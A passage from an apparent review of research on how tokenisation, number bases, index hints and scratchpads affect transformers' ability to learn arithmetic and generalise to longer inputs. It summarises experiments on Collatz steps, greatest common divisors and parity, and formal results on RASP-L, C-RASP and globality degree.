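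The effect was small on ordinary text. Removing the signal from a model of 124 million weights raised its loss from 3.28 to 3.40, compared with 5.33 for a model that could not use earlier tokens at all. Wu and colleagues found that preparation mattered more in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion weights they tested. The minimal computation hypothesis is therefore best read as describing a tendency of small models on tasks where preparing ahead does not help. It may fail for a large model, or for a task too hard to finish in the last pass.

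### Three-digit sums and longer ones

The experiment covers only the 500,500 sums that total at most 999. A full training run used 200,000 batches of 256 sums, or about 51 million examples. If the training program drew fresh sums for each batch, the model saw practically every sum dozens of times, apart from the 500 in the test. The test therefore measures whether a model can fill small gaps in a nearly complete table. A patchwork could do that well, so even the perfect score for digit tokens does not show that the model learned a procedure.

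The design also removes the difficulties of longer numbers. Leading zeros kept every number at three digits, so the columns always lined up. A model that writes one token from the range 0 to 999 cannot write 1,000. On longer sums, a model with three-digit tokens also has to carry from one token to the next. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) reports that language models add less accurately once a number takes more than one token.

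Barman and colleagues show that a model can add numbers of familiar lengths accurately without learning a general rule. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, on sums of numbers with up to six digits. They then changed how the model read and wrote numbers. It received each number as a single specially encoded token along with its digits in aligned columns, and a separate component wrote the answer digit by digit, starting from the units. Accuracy on sums of up to six digits rose from 30% to 99.5%, but it was only 58% on numbers one or two digits longer and 1.4% on numbers three or four digits longer.

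They found a similar gap inside the Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights. After extra training signals about digits and carries, a probe could read the last digit of the sum from the model's internal activity with 85% accuracy, up from 13%, but the model still failed on longer sums. Better input and output tokens can thus produce near-perfect answers and clearer internal representations within the training range without teaching the model a method that works beyond it.

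### Comparing models with different tokens

In deployed models, one tokeniser handles both input and output, so nobody can vary them separately without retraining the model. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group as the two-by-two experiment, points out that Llama 3 has to produce 578 as a single token, while Gemma 2 produces it one digit at a time. Baeumel and colleagues looked up the tokenisers of the model families that researchers evaluate most often. Several developers have changed their tokenisers between versions.

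| Developer | Digit tokens | Multi-digit tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2, CodeLlama | Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 |
| Microsoft | Phi-3 | Phi-4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, DeepSeek-Math 7B | DeepSeek-R1 |
| EleutherAI | Llemma | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia |
| Google | Gemma, Gemma 2 and 3 | |
| Alibaba | Qwen, Qwen 2 and 2.5 | |
| Mistral | Mistral | |
| OpenAI | | GPT-2 |
| Allen Institute for AI | | OLMo 2 |

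Papers rarely mention these differences. Baeumel and colleagues collected 120 papers on numerical reasoning from four major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 (about 9%) state how the models tokenise numbers. Another 83 (69%) test models of both kinds without saying so. Of the rest, 20 use only one kind, and 6 include a model whose tokeniser is not public. Only three of the 120 compare the two kinds and discuss how the difference in tokenisation affects the comparison.

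The 69% figure shows a gap in reporting, not that 83 papers reached wrong conclusions. A paper counts if it tests at least one model of each kind, even if its argument does not depend on the difference between them. Baeumel and colleagues say the effect could be anything from negligible to decisive. It should be smaller when a model can write out its reasoning.

Results from large models suggest that tokenisation is only one of several influences. Kreitner and colleagues tested models from 2025 on addition and subtraction with up to 15 significant digits. With little or no written reasoning, the two models with digit tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 72% and 82% of the answers exactly right. Five models that they class as using larger tokens got between 50% and 77%. With long reasoning, GPT-5, one of those five, got 98% using nearly 3,800 tokens per problem, while Gemini 2.5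 Pro got 91%. These results don't rule out an effect of tokenisation, because the models also differ in size, training data and much else, but they show that token size alone is not enough to predict which model will be more accurate.

Before comparing two models on numbers, researchers should run the test questions and answers through each tokeniser and record the splits. Published descriptions are not always reliable. For example, Kreitner and colleagues put Qwen3 in the multi-digit group, although earlier Qwen models use digit tokens. The record should give the exact model version and the order of the digits. It should also include the tokens each model actually produced, since a model with multi-digit tokens can still write 578 as 5 and 78.

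Evaluations should also record whether each model could write intermediate steps or use a calculator, and how many tokens it wrote before its answer. Baeumel and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for models with digit and multi-digit tokens where possible, and Alqahtani and colleagues also call for open reporting of tokenisation choices. It helps to run the test twice, once with an immediate answer and once with written steps. If a model with digit tokens does better only when both models must answer immediately, the size of the output tokens is a plausible cause. If it does better in both conditions, the cause is probably something else.

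## Choosing a number base and predicting its cost

Researchers usually explain the effect of a format after they have trained the models. Zhou, Wang and colleagues, for example, found that base 10 needed less training data than base 1000 and then suggested a reason. Predicting how much training data a format needs would be more useful. Number bases are a good test case because every integer can be written exactly in any base, and we can work out by hand how a calculation changes between bases.

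### How a carry depends on earlier digits

Gomezjurado (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, predicts the cost of a base from how carries behave in it. The main example is 3n + 1. To compute it by hand, we triple the units digit, add 1, write down what fits in the column and carry the rest. In each later column, we triple the digit and add the carry from the right, which is 0, 1 or 2.

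For n = 173 the answer is 520. In base 6 the columns stand for 1, 6, 36 and so on, so 173 is written as 445 (4 × 36 + 4 × 6 + 5). In base 8 it is written as 255 (2 × 64 + 5 × 8 + 5).

| Column | Base 6 | Base 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 × 5 + 1 = 16: write 4, carry 2 | 3 × 5 + 1 = 16: write 0, carry 2 |
| Middle | 3 × 4 + 2 = 14: write 2, carry 2 | 3 × 5 + 2 = 17: write 1, carry 2 |
| Left | 3 × 4 + 2 = 14: write 2, carry 2 | 3 × 2 + 2 = 8: write 0, carry 1 |
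| Answer | 2224 | 1010 |

When a number is tripled in base 6, the carry each digit passes on doesn't depend on the carry it receives. The digit 4, for example, gives 12, 13 or 14, so it always passes on 2. Each digit of the answer therefore depends on only two neighbouring digits of the input. In base 8, the carry passed on does depend on the carry received for the digits 2 and 5. A 2 gives 6, 7 or 8, so it passes on a carry only if it receives a carry of 2. A 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, so it passes on 1 if it receives no carry and 2 otherwise.

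Replacing 173 with 169 shows the difference, since it changes only the last digit of the input in both bases. In base 6, the input goes from 445 to 441 and the answer from 2224 to 2204. In base 8, the input goes from 255 to 251 and the answer from 1010 to 774, so every digit of the answer changes and it gets shorter. Since the model writes the leftmost digit first, in base 8 it may have to process the whole input before it writes anything.

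The carry measure expresses how much a digit's outgoing carry depends on its incoming carry. For 3n + 1, the incoming carry can rise from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 2, so the eight digits of base 8 give 16 cases. The outgoing carry changes in two of them, once for the digit 2 and once for the digit 5, so the measure is 1/8. The same count gives 1/2 in base 2 and zero in base 6 or any other base divisible by 3.

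### How many examples each base needs

To test the measure, Gomezjurado trained transformers with about 11 million weights on 3n + 1 in six even bases. Each model trained for up to 30,000 steps on a fixed set of distinct integers between 1 and 200,000. The data threshold is the number of distinct integers a model needed to reach 90% accuracy on integers outside its training set.

The threshold was about 400 integers in base 6, 6,000 in base 8 and 7,300 in base 2. Across the six bases, its rank correlation was 0.94 with the carry measure, where 1 means identical rankings, but only 0.32 with input length. Integers in this range have up to seven digits in base 6 and six in base 8, yet base 6 needed about a fifteenth as many examples. Base 2, with up to 18 digits, needed only about a fifth more than base 8.

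The low threshold in base 6 makes sense if the model learned the local rule. Base 6 has only 36 possible pairs of neighbouring digits, so 400 integers contain each pair dozens of times. In base 8, the training data must also include carries that pass through several columns. In related base-8 experiments, Gomezjurado removed the odd numbers whose carries ran through more than two columns from the training data, and accuracy on odd inputs stalled at 38%.

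With enough data, models reached full accuracy in every base, so these bases only increased the amount of data needed to learn the rule. Gomezjurado's earlier experiments, which used one step of the Collatz sequence (halve even numbers, apply 3n + 1 to odd ones), had suggested that transformers cannot learn the task in binary. The training integers came from a range of only 10,000. The base-2 model reached 56% accuracy, then fell to zero and never recovered.

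A correlation across only six bases could be due to chance. Gomezjurado therefore chose some comparisons between bases before training, which prevents selecting favorable ones afterwards, and also tested other functions, including 5n + 1, which moves the advantage to different bases. The measure for 5n + 1 is zero in base 10, where the digit 3 gives 15 to 19 depending on the incoming carry and so always passes on 1. It is not zero in base 6, where the digit 1 gives 5 to 9 and can pass on either 0 or 1. This test helps separate the carry explanation from the possibility that transformers simply work better in base 6.

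Another task was whole-number division by 3, which passes a remainder from left to right. In a base divisible by 3, the remainder a digit leaves depends only on that digit. The base made a difference, although Gomezjurado had expected none because the remainder travels in the direction the model writes. The model needed between 425 and 534 integers in bases 6 and 12, but between about 2,400 and 3,700 in bases 8, 10, 16 and 20. All the planned comparisons for division agreed with the measure.

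The effect also persisted in a larger model. A model with 2.8 million weights needed about nine times fewer integers in base 6 than in base 8, and one with 44 million weights needed about eleven times fewer, although the larger model needed fewer integers in both bases.

The measure is better at separating bases into two groups than at ranking them within a group. In division, the four bases that needed the most data had similar thresholds, which rose slightly with the base while the measure fell. Another experiment tested 3n + 1 on decoder-only transformers, the design of most current language models. Base 6 passed 90% with 1,000 integers, while base 12 needed at least about twice as many, though the measure is zero for both. The measure doesn't account for the additional digits a model must learn in a larger base. The experiments also stop at 200,000, so they show how much data a model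 needs to learn the rule within a range, but not whether it would extend the rule to longer numbers.

### Addition with a different carry

Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, varied the value of the carry. Ordinary addition always carries a 1, but a consistent number system can carry something else if we also change the order of the digits. For example, if we relabel ordinary base 3 by swapping the digits 1 and 2, we count 00, 02, 01, 20, 22, 21, 10, 12, 11, so 02 means one, 01 means two and 20 means three. Adding 02 and 01 then gives 20, with a 0 in the units and a carry of 2.

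Other schemes carry different values for different pairs of digits. For two-digit numbers there are 16 valid schemes in base 4 and 125 in base 5, but many of them don't work for longer numbers. In one base-4 scheme, adding 001, 002 and 003 gives 322 or 022, depending on which pair we add first.

Dawes and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and reuse the same weights at each step, on all pairs of three-digit numbers in bases 3 to 5. They then tested the networks on numbers of up to ten digits. Networks that always carried the same value were almost perfect at six digits and still accurate at ten. Networks with irregular carries did much worse.

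Two properties of the carry correlated strongly with accuracy on six-digit numbers. The first was its fractal dimension, which measures how jagged the border is between carrying and not carrying in a table of every pair of numbers. Ordinary addition has a straight border, while an irregular scheme has one that stays jagged at every scale. The rank correlation between fractal dimension and accuracy was −0.872, so accuracy tended to be lower when the border was more jagged. The second was the share of sums of three numbers that give the same result whether the first two or the last two are added first, which had a correlation of 0.887 with accuracy.

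These results support the idea that the structure of the carry predicts how hard addition is to learn, but they are weaker evidence about formats than the correlations suggest. A scheme that breaks down on longer numbers is a different and messier function, so the notation isn't the reason a network learns it badly. The networks also read the digits in aligned columns, units first, so they didn't have to match columns, which was difficult for the transformers in earlier experiments.

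The regular schemes in base 5 give cleaner evidence about format. When Dawes and colleagues gave neighbouring digits similar codes in the usual order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, networks learned to carry 1 or 4 faster than 2 or 3. When they based the codes on the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, networks learned to carry 2 or 3 faster. How fast networks learned a given carry therefore depended on how the digits were coded.

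### The long Collatz step

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, found much larger differences between bases on a harder task. In their version of the Collatz sequence, an even number is halved and an odd number n becomes (3n + 1)/2. A long Collatz step starts from an odd number, applies the upward step (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd again. Starting from 27, two upward steps give 41 and 62, and one halving gives 31. The model is given 27 and must output 31 directly.

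Charton and Narayanan trained one transformer for each base from 2 to 57 on about 300 million random odd numbers up to a trillion. The models for bases 16, 24 and 32 got 99.7% of unseen numbers right. Accuracy was at least 88% in every even base except 38, where it was about 82%. It was below 82% in most odd bases, including 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3.

The accuracies cluster at a few levels. Eleven of the 28 odd-base models ended at 70% to 71%, and eight at 55% to 56%. This happens because the models learn whole classes of inputs at a time, and the last binary digits of a number determine both loop lengths. For example, a number ending in 011 in binary takes exactly two upward steps. The table lists the first classes the models learned.

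| Binary ending of the input | Upward steps | Halvings | Share of odd numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1011 | 2 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 1101 | 1 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 00111 | 3 | 1 | 6.25% |
| 00101 | 1 | 3 | 6.25% |
| 10011 | 2 | 2 | 6.25% |
| 101111 | 4 | 1 | 3.1% |

The base-3 model had learned only the first class, which accounts for its 25% accuracy. The base-11 model had learned the first two, the models at 55% had learned the first four, and those at 71% had learned all seven. Accuracy was above 95% on the classes a model had learned and below 1% on the rest. Models learned the classes in the same order in every base, even though only some bases show binary endings directly. The base-15 and base-17 models both scored 81%, and on 98% of the numbers they were either both right or both wrong.

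In most errors, the model did the arithmetic correctly but applied the wrong number of steps. For example, the sequence from 13 goes to 20, 10 and then 5, which takes one upward step and two halvings. A model that has learned only single halvings stops at 10. In odd bases, about 70% of wrong answers were exactly the right answer multiplied by a small power of two, such as two or four. Even-base models made a similar mistake, but they nearly always ended their answers with an odd digit, as every training answer did, so the ratio of their answer to the right one was slightly off a power of two. When a problem required more upward steps than a model had learned, the model usually applied the largest number it had learned.

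Charton and Narayanan conclude that the models learn a patchwork rather than a general algorithm. Even the base-24 model failed on every number with eleven or more upward steps. Such numbers make up one in 1,024 odd numbers, so a model can fail on all of them and still score 99.7%.

The patchwork is unusually orderly, however. Each piece is an exact calculation that follows the mathematics of the problem and works on numbers the model has never seen. The models lack a way to repeat a step as many times as the input requires. Charton and Narayanan point out that ordinary computer programs also have limits, such as a largest integer they can store. The comparison is only partly fair, because a programmer can state such a limit in advance, whereas the researchers had to find the models' limits by sorting errors according to binary endings.

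How the odd-base models recognise binary endings is unknown. Charton and Narayanan suspected that the models first convert the input to binary, so they trained 108 models to convert between bases. Only 8 reached 98% accuracy, all on easy conversions such as base 4 to base 8. Most of the others scored below 0.2%.

### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers to find this divisor for pairs of numbers up to a million and tested whether they could produce each answer from 1 to 100.

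| Base | Accuracy on random pairs | Answers from 1 to 100 that the model gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 61% | 2 |
| 2 | 82% | 7 |
| 10 | 85% | 13 |
| 30 | 95% | 27 |
| 420 | 97% | 38 |

The scores in the first column make the models look better than they are because 61% of random pairs have no common divisor greater than 1. The base-31 model scores 61% by almost always answering 1.

Each model learned a list of divisors and answered with the largest one on its list that divided both numbers. In base 10 the list held products of 2s and 5s, such as 4, 20 and 25, because the last two digits show whether a number is divisible by them. The model answered 5 for a pair whose greatest common divisor was 15, and 1 for a pair whose greatest common divisor was 7. Bases with many small prime factors did best because the last digits of a number in those bases show whether it is divisible by more of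 the possible divisors. Larger models didn't help. In base 30, a one-layer model with under 300,000 weights scored 93.3%, and a model with 714 million weights scored 93.4%.

Some models later learned divisors that their base does not make obvious. In base 1000, one model made no visible progress for about 100 training rounds of 300,000 examples each, then learned to recognise divisibility by 3 within about five rounds. Researchers call this sudden improvement after a long delay grokking.

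The choice of training examples mattered as much as the base. In a uniform sample up to a million, 90% of numbers are above 100,000, so a model almost never sees an easy case such as 6 and 9. Charton changed the sampling so that one-digit numbers were as common as six-digit ones, and the number of correct answers in base 10 rose from 13 to 48. When he also made large common divisors more frequent, the number rose to 65 in base 10 and to 91 in the best large bases. Base 10 had therefore made most of the answers hard to learn, and better examples removed much of that difficulty.

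The models still did not learn a general method. Charton describes their method as a sieve that adds primes one at a time, whereas Euclid's algorithm, the standard procedure, uses repeated division and works for any pair of numbers. Even the models with 91 correct answers missed every prime above 53.

Xu et al. (2025), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, report a related effect for remainders. Transformers generalise less well when the number base does not match the number they divide by, as the paper's theory predicts. In base 10, the last digit is enough to find the remainder after division by 5, but the remainder after division by 7 depends on every digit.

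### A higher cost or a lasting gap

Gomezjurado found that every base reached full accuracy with enough data, while Charton and Narayanan found wide gaps between bases after 300 million examples. The two results are compatible, partly because the tasks depend on different information. In an even base, the carry is the only difficult part of computing 3n + 1. A long Collatz step also requires the input's last binary digits, which can be determined from its last few digits in an even base. In base 8, the last digit gives the last three binary digits, and a probe can read them even from an untrained network.

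An odd base makes a number's binary ending hard to read. A number in base 3 is odd if it contains an odd number of odd digits, so a model has to look at every digit to find even the last binary digit. This is the parity problem, which transformers can express but have great trouble learning. The carry measure doesn't account for how easily a model can read the binary ending. Base 6 has a carry measure of zero for 3n + 1, but it did slightly worse on the long step than bases 16 and 32, whose digits show more of the binary ending.

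The threshold experiments tested only even bases. Models eventually learned the task in all of them, but this result does not extend to odd bases. In Gomezjurado's earlier experiments on the ordinary Collatz step, the base-3 model was still at 46% after 500,000 training steps.

The studies also measured different things. Gomezjurado varied the number of training examples and recorded how many each base needed. Charton and Narayanan gave every base roughly the same training budget and recorded the final accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model that did poorly was learning slowly or would never succeed. Some results suggest that some of their models were only slow. All bases learned the classes in the same order, and each new class tends to be rarer than the ones before it. Final accuracy also varied, with base 7 reaching 70% in one set of runs and only 37% in another with the same kind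 of training data.

Charton and Narayanan showed the models more numbers with long loops, since a similar change had helped models learn common divisors. The base-24 model went from 99.7% to 100%, but nearly every odd-base model fell to almost zero, which suggests that rarity is not the whole problem. The odd-base models seem to need many examples of the easiest class before they can learn anything else.

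Even bases therefore seem to differ in how much training they need. For odd bases the evidence is less clear. Nobody has shown that a transformer cannot learn the long step in base 3, but neither 300 million examples nor a richer mix of them was enough. The models also had to answer in one go. A model that could write out each step of the sequence would face a different problem, because it could check after every step whether to continue.

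## Working out which formats a transformer can learn from

Experiments like those on odd bases cannot show that a transformer is unable to learn a rule, because more training might have helped. Theory can settle some of these cases. Researchers can try to write a short program for the task using only the operations a transformer has, or they can count how many tokens a model must combine to get any information about the answer. The program and the count both depend on the format, so researchers can use either method to predict the effect of changing the format before they train a model.

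### Programs that run like a transformer

RASP, a programming language from 2021, describes what a transformer can do in one pass. A RASP program takes a sequence of tokens and returns a sequence of the same length. A line can change every item separately, for example by adding 1 to each, or it can combine, for each position, the values of the earlier positions that meet some condition. The second operation imitates attention, the part of a transformer that lets one token use information from others. RASP doesn't allow loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each line needs at most one layer, so a short program fits in a small model.

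A transformer can in theory carry out some RASP programs that are hard for it to learn. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L. All numbers in RASP-L are small integers, and programs can use positions only to check which of two comes first or to move one place forward or back. Programs cannot calculate the middle of the input, for example, because position signals that support this would probably not carry over to longer inputs.

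Counting has a short RASP-L program. Given "2 5 >", the model must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. The program looks up the two numbers in the question and the most recent token. If that token is ">", it writes the first number. If the token equals the second number, it stops, and otherwise it writes the next number up. None of these steps depends on the length of the sequence. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly up to length 100. When every training sequence had the same length, transformers failed completely on longer sequences.

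Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjecture that a transformer will probably extend a task to longer inputs under three conditions:

- The task is realisable, meaning that one setting of the weights gives the right next token at every length.
- The solution is simple, meaning that someone can write it as a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are diverse enough that no shorter program fits them while failing on other inputs.

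The conjecture rests on the idea that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues compared this idea with a rival theory, in which networks learn the formula of lowest polynomial degree. Their models read 20 bits and had to answer 1 only if every bit was 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, so the lowest-degree formula ignores them. The shortest RASP-L program is a single line that checks all 20 bits for a 0. The trained transformer answered every test question correctly when the 0 was among the last five bits, as the RASP-L theory predicts.

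Whether a transformer learns a general rule for copying strings depends on the input. If every symbol in a string is different, a program can copy it by finding the last symbol it wrote in the original and writing the one that follows. In a string such as "a b a a b", a appears several times, so the program has to keep track of positions. Models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, all different, copied strings of 50 perfectly, while models trained on strings made of only two symbols failed on strings longer than those in training.

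### Labelling the digits of a sum

Ordinary addition is hard to write in RASP-L because the program has to calculate with positions to find matching digits, and because carries move from right to left while the answer is written from left to right. Index hints, the labels in front of the digits, remove the first problem. With them, 54 + 37 becomes a5 b4 + a3 b7. Reversing the answer removes the second problem, so the model writes 91 as b1 a9.

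To write the tens digit, the program finds the label a in both numbers, reads 5 and 3, and checks for a carry. The previous column held 4 and 7, which add up to more than 9, so the program adds 1 and writes 9. If the previous column had added up to exactly 9, the program would check the digit it wrote there, which is 0 if a carry came in and 9 if not. The program never has to look back more than one column.

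Without these changes, models did no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than those in training. With index hints, they handled longer sums of random digits in both orders. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues then tested sums with the longest possible carry chains, such as 381 + 619. In reversed order, most of the 20 runs got every such 50-digit sum right once the training sums exceeded about 40 digits. In ordinary order, the models failed on all the longer chains.

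Addition with the answer in ordinary order also has a RASP-L program, but a much longer one, and random sums contain so few long carry chains that a model can fit them with a shortcut. When every carry-chain length was equally common in training, models learned to add in ordinary order too, even with the longest carry chains. Reversing the answer made addition easier to learn, but it wasn't essential once the digits had labels.

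### A scratchpad that made a task harder

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues also used labels in a scratchpad for parity. For the bits 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the input is a0 b0 c1 d1 e0 and the model writes "+ c − d +". A plus sign means the count of ones so far is even. The model finds the first 1 at c and changes the sign, then finds the next at d and changes it back. All the models trained with this scratchpad on strings of up to 40 bits got 50-bit strings right, while models that had to answer immediately did no better than chance on longer strings.

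But a scratchpad made models worse at finding the most frequent symbol in a list. A transformer can count all the symbols in parallel and pick the largest count, and models trained without a scratchpad did well on longer lists. Models trained with a scratchpad wrote out each symbol's count, in ascending order, before answering. This requires sorting the counts and turning them into written numbers, so the RASP-L program is longer. These models learned more slowly and gave fewer correct final answers on longer lists. Listing the symbols in order of appearance, which requires no sorting, had a similar effect.

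The conjecture is useful for designing formats, but researchers can't always tell in advance what it predicts. There is no practical way to find the shortest program that fits a set of training data, so Zhou, Bradley and colleagues can't say how diverse the data must be or how far a model will generalize. Failing to find a short program also doesn't prove that none exists.

### A guarantee for an idealised learner

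*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) made the idea precise enough for proofs. It uses C-RASP, a language in which a program counts the tokens so far that meet some condition, then adds and compares the counts. For example, a program needs two counts and one comparison to check whether a string has more a's than b's. An extended version of the language can also use position in a limited way, to refer to nearby tokens or to a repeating pattern such as every third token.

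Their guarantee concerns a series of transformers, each able to read longer inputs than the last. The transformer that can read n tokens must give the right answer on every input of up to n/2 tokens. Among the transformers that do so, the learner picks one close to the simplest, according to a penalty on properties including the number of layers and the size and precision of the weights. If a C-RASP program for the task exists, then from some n onwards every transformer in the series is also right on inputs of up to n tokens.

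The proof works because the penalty stays below a fixed limit, which leaves only finitely many algorithms for the whole series. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, so once the training inputs are long enough to include a failure for every wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain.

Huang, Yang and colleagues also proved that these idealised transformers cannot copy arbitrary strings of every length. Suppose the first half of an input holds N bits and the second half must repeat them. Everything the second half can use from the first half fits into a message of C × log N bits, where C depends on the model but not on N. Such a message can distinguish only about N^C strings, but there are 2^N strings of N bits. For large enough N, two different strings produce the same message, so the model must copy at least one wrongly.

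The same limit applies to adding two numbers of any length in the plain format. For this kind of transformer, labels therefore have a different kind of effect from reversal. Without them (or embeddings that mark each digit's place), no fixed solution works for every length, however much training data the model gets. Parity has no C-RASP program either.

Huang, Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and the test inputs had 101 to 150. As predicted, the models generalized to the longer inputs for all 13 languages for which the researchers had found programs, and failed on the four they had proved have no program.

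Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, ran a larger test on 125 regular languages (those that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check). They also found a procedure that automatically decides whether such a language has a C-RASP program, so the prediction no longer depends on a researcher's skill at writing one. On languages with a program, models trained on strings of up to 50 symbols were nearly perfect on strings of up to 500. On the other languages, accuracy soon collapsed as strings got longer. Even similar languages can differ in whether they have a program, as strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" have one but strings built from "ab" and "aabb" do not.

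The successes in this test are weaker evidence than the failures. For each language, the researchers chose the model settings that did best on the longest strings, tried up to 1,000 random starting points to get five models that were perfect on short strings, and plotted the best of the five. A success therefore shows that training can find a general solution, but not that a typical run will. For the failures, even this search found no model that worked.

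### How many tokens a model must combine

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a different obstacle, which can stop a model from learning a task even at a fixed length. The globality degree of a task is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the count of each token in the whole input, give some useful information about the answer. Information counts as useful if, as the input gets longer, it shrinks no faster than some fixed inverse power of the length.

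Their main example is the cycle task. The input lists the connections between 2n points, which form either one loop of 2n points or two loops of n points each, and the model must say whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 connections look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7. The number of steps needed also grew roughly exponentially with n in models of up to 85 million weights.

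Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to do better than chance if and only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs get longer. They proved the "only if" half for one variant of the cycle task, in which the points form either one loop of 3n points or three loops of n. A transformer of reasonable size doesn't learn to beat chance on this task in a reasonable number of steps. The proof assumes random starting weights and position encodings, attention that looks both ways along the input, and training on the exact average over all possible inputs. Nobody has proved the "if" half, that a constant globality degree is enough for learning.

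Parity shows how the format changes the globality degree. Suppose the model must say whether the number of ones among the first four bits of a longer string is odd, and those bits are 1, 0, 1, 1. There are three ones, so the answer is 1, meaning odd. Knowing any three of the four bits leaves 0 and 1 equally likely. The count of ones in the whole string helps slightly at most, because it includes the irrelevant bits. The model therefore has to combine all four bits, and with 40 relevant bits it would have to combine all 40.

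In a scratchpad, the model can write the parity after each bit.

| Bit | Parity so far | New parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each new parity depends on at most two tokens, the next bit and the parity just written, so the globality degree is 2 no matter how many bits the full parity depends on.

Changing the position encoding could also help. Suppose a model must tell whether an odd number of 10 particular bits in a 1,024-bit string are 1s, but isn't told which 10 matter. If it tracks nine of the right bits and one wrong one, it still does no better than guessing, so training gives no signal that it is close. Abbe and colleagues point out that a position encoding could give the 10 relevant bits one value and all the others zero. A transformer would then probably be able to learn the task, because it would only have to count the 1s among the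 marked bits and learn which of the 11 possible counts are odd. Abbe and colleagues present this as an expectation, not a result, but embeddings that mark a digit's place help with addition in a similar way.

The parity of a whole string has a very low globality degree, because the count of ones gives the answer immediately. Yet transformers often fail to learn it, especially for long strings. A high globality degree is therefore stronger evidence that a transformer will struggle with a task than a low one is that it will succeed.

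### Scratchpads that extend to longer problems

Writing out the steps makes a task easier to learn, but doesn't guarantee that the model can handle more steps than it was trained on. Abbe and colleagues had a model trace a path through the cycle task one point at a time, which lowered the globality degree to 3. The model quickly learned paths of 6 steps but failed on paths of 12, even though the total number of points was the same.

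An inductive scratchpad fixed this. When the model writes a new step, it can attend only to the question and the previous step, and the positions are renumbered as if the previous step were the first. Every step then looks like the same small problem, so the model no longer needs to learn how many steps there are. The table shows how far this method extended other tasks.

| Task | Change to the input | Longest in training | Length reached |
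|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Random spaces between the bits | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits |
| Addition | Random spaces between the digits | 10 digits | 18 digits |
| Addition by shifting the numbers | Random tokens added | 4 digits | 26 digits |

The last method extended the furthest relative to its training length, but it needs the least natural input. The models still didn't add numbers of arbitrary length, so the results show that they extended a learned rule well beyond their training lengths, but don't prove that they learned a complete procedure.

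Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, found a parity scratchpad that avoids looking up positions. The model writes "even", "odd", "even", "odd" and so on, until it has written one more word than there are ones in the input. For 1101, which has three ones, it writes four words and ends on "odd". The model only has to compare two counts, which C-RASP allows. Models trained with this scratchpad on strings of up to 30 bits stayed accurate at 60 bits, while models trained with a more ordinary scratchpad did not. The reported results come from the three best runs, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer strings, so a typical run may do worse.

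No C-RASP program computes parity when the model must answer immediately. The scratchpad works because each new word requires only a small decision that a C-RASP program can make.

Kraus and colleagues also explain why index hints help. They prove that with a fixed set of symbols and standard position encodings, even transformers that use a scratchpad can reliably generalise to longer inputs only on problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve. If the set of labels can grow with the input, so that every position has its own label, transformers can learn to carry out any computer program on inputs longer than those in training. This result also assumes an idealised learner. The model must have seen every label in training, so Kraus and colleagues started the labels at a random point in each example, much as McLeish and colleagues had done with their position signals.

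Their method also records each change of a value, such as "0 to 1", instead of only the new value. Otherwise, a model would have to find the latest mention of a value to know what it currently is, which transformers don't reliably do in long texts. With the changes recorded, it can count them instead. For example, a switch that started off is now on if it has gone from off to on one more time than from on to off.

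A scratchpad must also be long enough. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a scratchpad for parity must grow in proportion to the input length in transformers whose attention units each read exactly one token at a time. In such a model, a limited number of input bits determines each scratchpad token. If the scratchpad is too short, some choice of those bits determines every step and the final answer while leaving other bits free. Flipping any one of the free bits changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model is wrong on some inputs. A scratchpad of meaningless filler would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input length.

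### When a program exists but training fails

The guarantee for C-RASP doesn't specify how long the training inputs have to be. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, note that no general method can calculate this length for the full language. A task may therefore count as learnable even though no realistic amount of data would be enough.

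The theory predicts that transformers should extend parity to longer strings when the number of ones is limited, but in experiments they don't. The prediction follows from the fact that a C-RASP program can solve this task. If a string may contain at most 50 ones, for example, the program can list the acceptable counts, 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50, and check each count.

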